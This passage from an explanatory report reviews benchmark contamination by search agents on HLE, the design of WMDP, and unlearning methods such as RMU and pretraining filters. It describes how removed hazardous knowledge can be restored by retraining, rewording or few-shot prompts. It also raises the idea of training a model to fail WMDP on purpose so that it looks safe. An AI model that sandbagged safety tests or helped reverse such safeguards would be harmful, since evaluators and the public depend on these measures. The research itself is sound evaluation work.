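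The count of contaminated HLE questions is approximate. The check misses copies on other websites and Hugging Face copies without "hle" in their address. It would also flag an unrelated Hugging Face page with "athlete" in its address, because the word contains "hle". Finally, an agent may retrieve a page without using it.

Han and colleagues also found signs of leaks outside Hugging Face. When they limited searches to pages from before HLE's release, scores fell, most clearly for Sonar Deep Research. Newer pages must therefore have helped, and some of them probably discussed or copied the test. This evidence is weaker than the result from blocking Hugging Face, because Perplexity's date filter depends on information that many pages lack.

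The 3.4% figure may also be specific to Perplexity. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's previews of datasets. Any update to the tools could change that.

A later paper, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), examines more than web addresses. It covers six sets of medical questions, including the medical parts of MMLU and HLE. Its main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, exposes its search queries, the pages it visits, its summaries and its reasoning, so the researchers can check whether it used a leaked answer.

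Memory also affects tests of search, such as BrowseComp, whose questions have answers that are hard to find online. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, got 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions right without searching. Its score fell to 8.0% when it had a search tool but every document that supported the right answers had been removed. The model seems to have abandoned correct answers because the search did not confirm them. When accuracy falls after a tester blocks a source, the lost answers can therefore include some that the agent already knew.

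### Blocklists and transcript checks

Developers now describe how they keep models from finding HLE's answers. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, with and without tools. A summary on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website gives the details from the system card, Anthropic's report on the model and its risks. The company blocked websites known to discuss HLE, both in search results and when the model tried to open a page. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read every transcript and flagged any in which Mythos Preview appeared to have found an answer in a source about HLE. Anthropic marked the answers in confirmed cases as wrong. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

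Reading the transcripts also helps, because a blocklist covers only the sites someone thought to include. But the reviewing model can miss a leak too, particularly if a page gives the answer without mentioning HLE.

Marking every confirmed case as wrong is also quite strict. Suppose a model finds leaked answers to 3% of the questions and would have solved 60% of those without help. Counting the leaked answers raises its score by up to 1.2 points, while marking them all wrong lowers it by 1.8 points. Rerunning those questions with the source blocked would be fairer but would take more work.

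Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes the full blocklists for HLE and BrowseComp. Other testers can use the same lists, so that no agent gains an unfair advantage by opening sites its rivals can't. Even with identical lists, results from different months are hard to compare. Chen et al. (2026) note that a test on the live web becomes easier or harder as pages change, and that companies don't disclose how their search tools choose results. A tester can avoid both problems by giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents, but then the test doesn't measure how well an agent handles the real web.

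### Private, rolling and fresh questions

Keeping questions private prevents most accidental leaks, but not all, because a tester has to send the questions to the developer's computers to test a model that runs only there. The bigger drawback is that outsiders can't check the answers, so errors can go unnoticed for years. FutureHouse and the team at Alibaba found the errors in HLE's answer key because the questions were public.

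A test with matching public and private parts, such as MMLU-CF, avoids some of these problems. Outsiders can check the public questions, and comparing scores on the two parts shows whether models have memorised them. HLE also has private questions for detecting memorisation, but Scale Labs publishes no scores on them.

Rolling replacement means adding new questions and retiring old ones. LiveBench, for example, takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Zhao and colleagues object that this makes testing expensive, because someone has to write or collect the new questions and run the models again. Scores from different editions also aren't comparable unless the tester runs the older models on the new edition.

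Yang and colleagues recommended new exams that are each used only once, like weekly programming contests. Developers now use mathematics olympiads this way. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 69.3% for its predecessor. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) notes that the exam took place in March, after the model's training cutoff, and concludes that this rules out contamination. That is correct for training data if the cutoff date is accurate.

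The questions in such an exam can soon end up in training data. The training data for Anthropic's Opus 5 runs to May 2026, after the USA olympiad, and the company tested the model on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad instead. Olympiads also have only a handful of problems, so one hard problem can change a score a lot. Most of the subjects HLE covers have no yearly exam.

### Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index

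In 2026 Artificial Analysis moved a growing share of its main index to private tests, saying it wanted to prevent gaming. It reported that tests with private questions or answers made up 40% of the weight in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. They make up 60% in version 5, which came out on 28 October. The other 40% comes from four public tests, including HLE-Diamond.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fell further behind in the new version. In version 4.3, the best of them was 3 points below the top model. In version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI had not yet released, scored 46, 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5. The best models with weights already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32. IT之家 concludes that the new version removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public tests.

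If that were the main reason, open-weight models should do worst on the private tests. The published results for four of the nine tests don't show this.

| Test | Weight | Private | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | No | 37% | Claude Opus 5.5: 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 34% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | No | 67% (highest) | – |
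| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes | 25.5% | Gemini 4 Argon: 25.7% |

The two widest gaps are on public tests. At the weights above, HLE-Diamond accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus 5.5. Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for at most another 4.4, since Opus scored no higher than Astra there. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, Opus 5.5 had the highest score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Kimi and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which were level.

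The tasks also changed in other ways. In FrontierCode 2.0, a model changes the code of a real software project, and the score depends on whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. A change that fails a single essential check scores zero. Version 5 also gives more weight to long tasks that a model carries out with tools. Open-weight models may be worse at this kind of work. If so, they would have fallen behind even if every question had been public.

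Contamination may still have inflated some of the open-weight models' earlier scores. To find out, Artificial Analysis would have to test the same models on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty. If open-weight models' scores dropped more on the private questions than closed models' scores did, leaks or tuning would be a likely reason.

Replacing so many tests also interrupts the record of progress, so Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5. The Progress Index places the main language models since November 2022 on one continuous scale.

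## WMDP, a test of knowledge close to weapons

Testers keep questions private so that models can't train on them and, when the questions cover dangerous knowledge, so that people who want to build a weapon can't read them. After a 2023 US executive order called for research into whether AI could help people develop such weapons, governments and AI developers were writing tests of this kind. Each test covered only a few routes to an attack, and few outsiders could see them. Li and colleagues argued that a model could do badly on these tests and still help with other routes, and that researchers outside the companies had no common test for trying out ways to make models safer.

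Li and colleagues therefore wrote 3,668 questions on material that was safer to publish, and released them in March 2024. Developing the questions cost more than $200,000, or about $55 each.

*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, reports that most leading AI companies now run proprietary biosecurity tests and that existing benchmarks are often small or narrow.

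### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. General science, such as what mitochondria do, should stay in a model. Instructions for making a weapon should be in neither a model nor a public test. WMDP's questions come from the middle level, specialist knowledge closely tied to those instructions.

WMDP tests precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. If the dangerous knowledge were how to open a particular bank's vault, a precursor would be something a thief has to learn first, such as how combination locks work. A neighbour would be a similar but less harmful skill, such as opening an old type of vault that banks no longer use. A component would be one part of the job, such as drilling through hardened steel.

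WMDP includes questions about research that makes known viruses more dangerous, because this knowledge is a precursor to designing new ones. Some chemistry topics range from harmless to highly sensitive, so the writers chose questions near the boundary. The cybersecurity questions cover the parts of a cyberweapon separately.

Because a developer might use unlearning to remove whatever WMDP tests, the writers also left out most defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, and preferred components that are mainly useful for attack. Separating the two is hardest in cybersecurity, where defenders study many of the same techniques as attackers.

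### Threat models, authors and checks

The writers started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take.

| Part | Questions | Steps in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Planning, design, production, testing, release |
| Chemistry | 408 | Obtaining materials, synthesis, purification and checking, transport, deployment |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Gathering information, finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, breaking in, keeping control unnoticed |

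The questions cover the steps unevenly. The biology part concentrates on agents that spread from person to person. Its questions on the release step are mostly about past attacks, because Li and colleagues chose not to add anything about releasing a pandemic agent. In cybersecurity, 1,242 questions (63%) are about finding weaknesses and preparing to exploit them, and only 20 are about gathering information. Li and colleagues consider the former the hardest step in most attacks. The largest group in chemistry, 127 questions, tests general knowledge of the materials. More than half of all the questions are about cybersecurity, so a single average would mostly reflect that part. Testers normally report a separate score for each of the three subjects.

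Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues immediately removed any question that experts thought sensitive. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged whether each question in those parts was sensitive. Lawyers then checked the set against US export controls, which restrict the spread of military and dual-use technical information. In biology alone, the reviewers removed 122 questions.

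This filtering makes WMDP safer to publish but removes the questions most relevant to testers. Li and colleagues write that several of the remaining biology topics consist mainly of knowledge that an unskilled person could get from ordinary online sources. A model with this knowledge gives its user less of an advantage.

### Answers that models can guess from the options

Multiple-choice questions sometimes give away their answers. For example, the correct option is often longer than the wrong ones because it needs more qualifications. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

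O'Brien and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, wanted to measure what a model knew without counting such tricks. They gave three models the four options for each biology question but not the question itself. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, about twice the rate of blind guessing. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. That number would have been only about 179 if their successes were unrelated, so some questions must be easy for all three to guess. Memorisation can't explain Llama 3.3's result, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

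Removing the 405 questions left a stricter subset of 868, called WMDP-Bio Robust. The published figures imply that the three models averaged about 30% on this subset without seeing the questions, slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing. Another model would probably score a little higher, because the removed questions included some that these three models had answered correctly by luck.

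O'Brien and colleagues made a second version in which the model never sees the options together. As in the Harness scoring of MMLU, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to whole answers, here adjusted for length. This doesn't work for questions that depend on comparing the options, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers. They dropped 197 such questions, leaving 1,076.

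O'Brien and colleagues describe the 405 questions as open to shortcuts, but a model may still need to know some biology to answer them. Suppose the text of a question about Mercury is removed, leaving only the options "It is the largest planet", "It has two moons", "It takes 88 days to go round the Sun" and "It is made mostly of gas". Someone who recognises that the options are about Mercury can still pick the only true one.

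Their own results suggest that many of the 405 questions test knowledge as well as exam technique. They trained one model on ordinary data and another on data with much of the text about hazardous biology removed. On the 405 questions, the first scored 73.3% and the second 56.8%, a difference of 16.5 points. On the other 868, the difference was only 9.3 points. If the 405 questions tested only exam technique, removing biology texts should have made little difference to the scores. The stricter subset of 868 therefore leaves out some questions that do test knowledge.

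Shortcuts matter much less for high scores than for low ones. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the company's Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on the full biology part. Even if it got all 405 guessable questions right, it must also have got 80% of the other 868 right, so it clearly has most of the knowledge tested. A score of 45% is much harder to interpret, because it could come from a model that has learned about a quarter of the answers and picks the rest at random, or from one that has learned none and tends to pick long options.

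### From a high score to danger

A high score alone doesn't mean a model is dangerous. The model must also be able to supply the more hazardous facts that WMDP leaves out, combine them into a workable plan and provide it when asked. The user must gain something they couldn't easily have found elsewhere, and be able to act on it.

Li and colleagues tested whether WMDP scores reflect knowledge of more hazardous facts. They gave the 122 biology questions that reviewers had removed to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy on these private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from two versions of one small model, and a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of up to 9 points. The private questions also came from the same writing project, so they may contain the same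 clues. The result supports using the public questions in place of somewhat more sensitive exam questions, but it doesn't show that a model with a high score could write instructions for a weapon.

Models that score about the same on a knowledge test can still differ in their ability to carry out a plan. Reflection assessed its model Beam with newer tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also helped to create WMDP, rather than with WMDP's biology part. Beam and Kimi K3 scored 61% and 60% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens. But on one task that required using software to work on DNA sequences in many steps, Kimi averaged 46% and Beam 28%. The task used only ten sequences, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

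The pathogen test is also meant to cover more of what a laboratory worker has to know. Its 100 questions deal with matters such as why an experiment has failed. The model has to pick all the correct statements from a list, rather than one option out of four, and gets no marks for a partly correct selection. With four statements, a random guess is right about 6% of the time. According to SecureBio, a score of 31% is above the median for experts answering questions in their own fields, and all 13 models that Reflection tested scored at least 48%.

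Even a demanding written test may not predict performance in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a test of laboratory troubleshooting questions on which a leading model scored 43.8% and experts scored 22.1%, but warns that such results may not carry over to complete experiments.

Li and colleagues anticipated the objection that materials and equipment are the real obstacle. They answer that automated laboratories and outsourcing may reduce this obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around it. Both points are reasonable grounds for testing knowledge, but a score still doesn't show how large the danger is.

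WMDP scores show very little about whether a model will refuse dangerous requests. In Meta's tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b refused only 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions. When Reflection tested the same model on the 398 high-risk requests in *BioTIER*, it refused 61%. WMDP's questions look like exam questions, so they rarely trigger the refusals that models are trained to give to dangerous requests. Refusal rates on BioTIER also varied widely between models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77% of the requests, while ten of the 13 models refused 36% or fewer. Two models with the same WMDP score could give a malicious user very different amounts of help, at least until the user finds a way round the refusals.

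Finally, a user may not be able to turn a model's knowledge into anything useful. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero, although both models had done about twice as well as the expert benchmark on the pathogen test. But one person using Kimi scored 56, far more than anyone else in that group. An average would hide this result, which matters because a single capable attacker could do great harm. The study had no group working without a model and no laboratory work, so it can't show how much of the 56 was due to Kimi.

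### What a low score can show

Li and colleagues' claim about low scores is harder to dismiss. They assume that a model with hazardous knowledge would also know most of the surrounding material. On this argument, a high score is necessary but not sufficient for danger, so the objections about planning, refusals and laboratory skill don't count against the claim.

The argument is convincing for a model trained in the ordinary way, because training on enough text to learn the most specialised facts in virology will almost certainly teach it the more common ones too. It is less convincing when a developer has tried to lower the score. Developers benefit from high scores on MMLU and HLE, but a company that wants to look safe benefits from a low score on WMDP. It could train a model to answer these public questions wrongly without removing the knowledge behind them. Even an honest attempt to remove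 that knowledge may remove the tested facts but leave others, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a lower WMDP score does not prove complete or lasting removal.

The check with 122 private questions is valuable because it compared a model before and after unlearning. If unlearning had affected only the kinds of question in the public set, the model should have kept more of its accuracy on the private set. Repeating the check with larger models, other unlearning methods and questions by different writers would give much stronger reason to trust low scores.

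A model can also use information it has not memorised. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without the hazardous texts still answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A low score is therefore less reassuring for a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model. This is true of a single fact, but a novice may need help to recognise or understand the right passage.

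Capable models seldom score low. In Reflection's comparison of open-weight models, the lowest score on the chemistry part was 58.6%. The argument from low scores applies mainly to small models and to models from which a developer has tried to remove the knowledge.

### WMDP and general ability

People often call WMDP a safety benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether such benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. Their term "safetywashing" means presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. If larger models automatically score better on a safety test, a company can train a larger model and announce that its models have become safer.

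Ren and colleagues first calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then combined them:

capability of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂,

where z is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and w is the benchmark's weight. They chose the weights so that the combined score captured as much as possible of the variation between models. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

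They then compared the capability score with each safety test by Spearman correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. For n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The four models in Li and colleagues' paper make a small example. Their order on MMLU is GPT-4, Yi-34B, Mixtral and Zephyr, and their order on WMDP's biology part is the same, so ρ is 1. On the cybersecurity part Yi and Mixtral change places. Each is then one position off, Σd² is 2, and ρ is 0.8.

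Scores on about half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined rose closely with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For WMDP, they reversed the scale, so a higher score means fewer correct answers and counts as safer. More capable models scored as less safe because they knew more of the answers, with correlations of −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity.

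Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing. A company that simply trains a larger model will normally get a worse result on it, so it can't pass the larger model off as a safety improvement. (Nine of the paper's 12 authors also worked on WMDP, but the conclusion follows directly from the sign of the correlations.)

However, the same numbers show that WMDP accuracy mostly measures general ability. As an example of a high correlation, Ren and colleagues cite the 0.82 between mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams. WMDP's correlation with the capability score is about as high. Ordinary capability benchmarks have an average correlation of only 0.68 with each other, though this comparison slightly exaggerates how much stronger WMDP's correlation is, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test.

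A company can therefore also do the reverse of safetywashing and mislead people by presenting a weak model's low score as a sign of safety. Reflection writes that Beam shows "limited WMDP-related capabilities". Beam scored 62.4% on chemistry, compared with 78.2% for GLM-5.3, the highest score in Reflection's comparison. Reflection had not yet filtered Beam's training data for particular kinds of harm, and refusals could not have lowered the score, because the company calculated it from the probabilities Beam gave to the answer letters. Beam probably just knows less chemistry. Its score is also nearly the same as GPT-4's in 2024.

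WMDP works as a safety measure when researchers compare one model before and after a safeguard is added and check that its general ability has not changed. Comparing different models is informative only if their general ability is similar. If two models have the same MMLU score but one scores 30 points lower on WMDP, the gap is probably due to something specific to hazardous knowledge. Without a check on general ability, WMDP measures only capability in three dangerous subjects.

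Ren and colleagues also write that models' potential for weaponisation rises significantly as they become more capable. That may well be true, but correlations between exam scores can't establish it, because the exams don't test planning, refusals or what a user could do with a model.

### How close the three parts are to saturation

The table shows the scores Li and colleagues reported for GPT-4 and the highest scores in two later comparisons of open-weight models. Meta's models date from 2025, and Reflection published its results in November 2026.

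| Part | GPT-4 (2024) | Highest in Meta's tests | Highest in Reflection's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82.2% | 86.4% | – |
| Chemistry | 64.7% | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 55.3% | – | – |

The biology part is close to saturation. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, about 4 points above GPT-4, and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3%. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the test can't separate Llama 4 Maverick from gpt-oss-120b. If the answer key has about as many errors as MMLU's, the highest attainable score is roughly 95% to 97%, about 10 points above these two models. Because several models already score this high, a developer can learn little from the test about rising biological risk.

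Saturation matters much less for unlearning. Researchers trying to lower a model's score from 86% towards 25% have plenty of room to see an effect, although shortcuts make low scores hard to interpret.

The chemistry questions leave more room for improvement. The three best models in Reflection's comparison scored between 77.0% and 78.2%, too close to rank, because the margin of error on 408 questions is about 4 points. But the lowest score was almost 20 points below the highest, so the questions still separate stronger models from weaker ones. The models might have scored higher if they had been able to reason first, but Reflection's program took the most probable letter straight after "Answer:" as the model's answer.

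In 2024, scores had by far the most room to rise in cybersecurity, where GPT-4 scored 55.3% and the three open models scored between 44% and 52%. Meta's comparison covers only biology and chemistry, and Reflection's covers only chemistry, so neither shows how much room remains in cybersecurity.

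## Removing the knowledge that WMDP tests

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method meant to lower a model's score on it to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Unlearning could protect better than refusals, because a user who gets past a refusal gains little if the model no longer has the knowledge. Researchers then use MMLU to check whether unlearning has harmed the model's other abilities, which *ICCU* (2026) calls "collateral damage".

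### How RMU changes a model

Li and colleagues' method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. RMU retrains the model on both hazardous and ordinary text. The hazardous text consists of biology papers, including those used to write WMDP's questions, and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary text comes from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues did not retrain the model on the WMDP questions themselves, because they wanted a method that removes a whole field of knowledge using only samples of it.

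Before the retraining starts, a program draws a random direction u, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and keeps it fixed. The forget term measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from a distant point in that direction:

L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖²,

where h_new is the retrained model's activation for a token and c sets how far away the point is. The retain term measures how far the activations on ordinary text have moved from those of the original model, h_old:

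L_retain = average over ordinary tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖².

Retraining adjusts the model to make the combined loss as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain.

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. If u is (0.6, 0.8), the target is (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token with the activation (1, −2) is at a squared distance of 2.9² + 7.2², or about 60, from the target. Suppose retraining has also shifted an ordinary token's activation from (0.5, 1.5) to (0.6, 1.4). The squared distance between those two points is only 0.02, but multiplying it by α adds 24 to the loss. Retraining therefore moves hazardous activations a long way while barely changing ordinary ones.

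In Zephyr-7B, RMU computes both loss terms at layer 7 and changes only layers 5, 6 and 7. The later layers then receive unusually large activations for hazardous text and can't process them properly. The size of the activations seems to matter more than their direction. An earlier version of the method steered them towards a vector meant to represent a novice, and a random vector of the same length worked just as well.

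### RMU's results on Zephyr-7B

| Test | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |

RMU removed about five-sixths of the model's lead over guessing in biology and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues left chemistry out because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. They also tried three existing methods, which did much worse. The one that worked best on biology lowered that score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by 7 points.

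Virology fell to the level of guessing, but it is such a small part of MMLU that the average dropped by only 0.3 points. Unlearning results therefore need separate scores for the subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Li and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the ordinary text, which came from general Wikipedia articles and so didn't indicate which parts of biology RMU should keep. They had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but these were so similar to the hazardous papers that RMU worked less well with them.

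A biology score of 31% is also suspiciously low. Always choosing the longest option would score 46%, so a model that had forgotten virology but could still guess from such cues might well score above 31%. RMU probably disrupts how the model reads these questions as well as what it knows about them. A larger model, Yi-34B, produced gibberish when Li and colleagues asked it a hazardous question after applying RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), whose method gets lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores, warns that low WMDP accuracy alone is not enough evidence of selective forgetting.

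### Hidden knowledge

A model's score can fall to the level of guessing while all the knowledge stays in the model. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowers Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point, which is about as well as RMU does on these two tests. The method redirects activations while the model is running and doesn't change the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone who can switch the redirection off can restore the original model.

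Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes the weights of only three layers. To look for hidden knowledge, they trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for a prompt that would bring the knowledge back failed on the unlearned Yi-34B, although it had quickly succeeded on the original. But when they trained an unlearned model further on the hazardous cybersecurity text, its WMDP score recovered.

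The knowledge may have recovered because it survived unlearning, or because the extra text taught it to the model again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell these apart. They took facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had a model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and asked about the remaining fifth. Retraining can't have taught the model those answers, so if the model gets them right, they must still have been in the weights.

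Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other methods, mainly on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The facts they tried to remove included historical dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They adjusted each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. The unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

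The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, recovering 88% of that would mean scoring 52.8%. Correcting both scores for guessing would lower the share recovered to about 79%. Some WMDP questions may also still be related, even though overlapping ones were removed. Even so, most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

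The test also shows why the classifier found so little. This kind of classifier reads a model's activations, but knowledge can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. They trained models on unrelated data after unlearning with RMU and a method called LLMU, and performance returned almost completely to its earlier level. Unrelated data can't teach a model virology, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there. They also found that showing the model five solved examples, or rewording the question, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Such a rise is possible only if accuracy started below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, which suggests that the unlearned model had stopped giving usable answers.

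Later methods have not solved the problem. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on WMDP's biology part and found that none could prevent relearning once the researchers had tried enough training settings. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a common method, NPO, on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy was 26% after unlearning but rose to 63% after retraining on 60 samples of the material the model was meant to forget, nearly matching the 63.7% that Li and colleagues measured before any unlearning. With a hardened version of NPO, accuracy was 36% after the same retraining.

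The hardened version is an improvement, but 60 samples is a weak test. Slower relearning is also hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time has no natural baseline, and that a method can slow retraining without removing any information.

How much this matters depends on who controls the weights. Li and colleagues developed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private, which can let a customer retrain a model and then apply unlearning before the customer uses it. Nobody can do this once the public has downloaded a model, and Li and colleagues say RMU doesn't reduce the risk from retraining open models. Doshi and Stickland's results with reworded questions are a problem for private models too, because any customer can reword a question.

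### Filtering the text before training

A model that never reads the hazardous text should have much less hidden knowledge to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats.

O'Brien and colleagues built the filter from the same collection of biology papers that Li and colleagues had used for RMU. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from the papers. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, which left more than 90% of the documents unflagged. The strong filter discarded every flagged document. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase a small classifier checked each flagged document and kept those it classified as harmless. Even when the classifier checked flagged documents in every phase,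 filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, extra harmless text replaced what the filter had removed.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, 868 questions without shortcuts | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
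| WMDP biology, each option scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered ones did no better than guessing. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a 7-point gain on one reading test, which has no obvious link to removing virology. Two training runs can probably differ by a few points by chance, so the strong filter's small loss on MMLU may also be due to chance.

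O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filter had merely removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 practice questions on other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them remained close to 10 points.

These results also suggest that 25% is the wrong target for unlearning. A model that never read the flagged papers still scored about 40% on the full biology part, using exam technique and general knowledge of biology. The score after RMU was lower, at 31%, although it comes from a different model. Unlearning should ideally leave a model behaving like one that never learned the material, so a much lower score is a reason to check for other damage.

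### How long the filtered models held out

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The models were still substantially resistant to relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards applied after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia text alone didn't change the filtered models' scores on biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

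An attack of 10,000 steps takes little computation in absolute terms. Each one took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run a short attack could run a longer one cheaply. They expect finding good training text to be the bigger obstacle, because dangerous material is harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers in their experiment, but they give no measurement of how much harder it is.

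Filtering alone gave no protection when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of hazardous papers. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the summary, but no combination of safeguards worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the summary.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions why the filtered models resisted retraining. The same model can have different weights that give exactly the same outputs, much as 6 × 4 and 3 × 8 both give 24. The version an attacker starts from affects how fast retraining works. The researchers rewrote the weights of one of the *Deep Ignorance* models in this way, which reversed the order in which two of the models recovered without changing what either could do beforehand.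 The speed of recovery therefore depends on more than how much knowledge is missing. The scores before retraining are still good evidence that the filtered models learned less. Running Deeb and Roger's test on the filtered models would help to settle why they resisted retraining, because it measures whether withheld answers come back at all.

The results also may not apply to current models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology, while the open models in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored between 78.1% and 86.4%. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it has read. But *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared small filtered and unfiltered models, with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that the larger the models, the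 further the filtered ones fell behind on the removed subject. The study measured how well each model predicted text on the subject, and did not use WMDP.

Developers may be able to make the unwanted knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone does. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on filtered text while repeatedly training it to predict the unwanted material less well. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much text to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one as to do the same with a model that had only been trained on filtered text. The unwanted material was medical papers, so the result still has to be repeated on WMDP's subjects.

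### Tuning to one test

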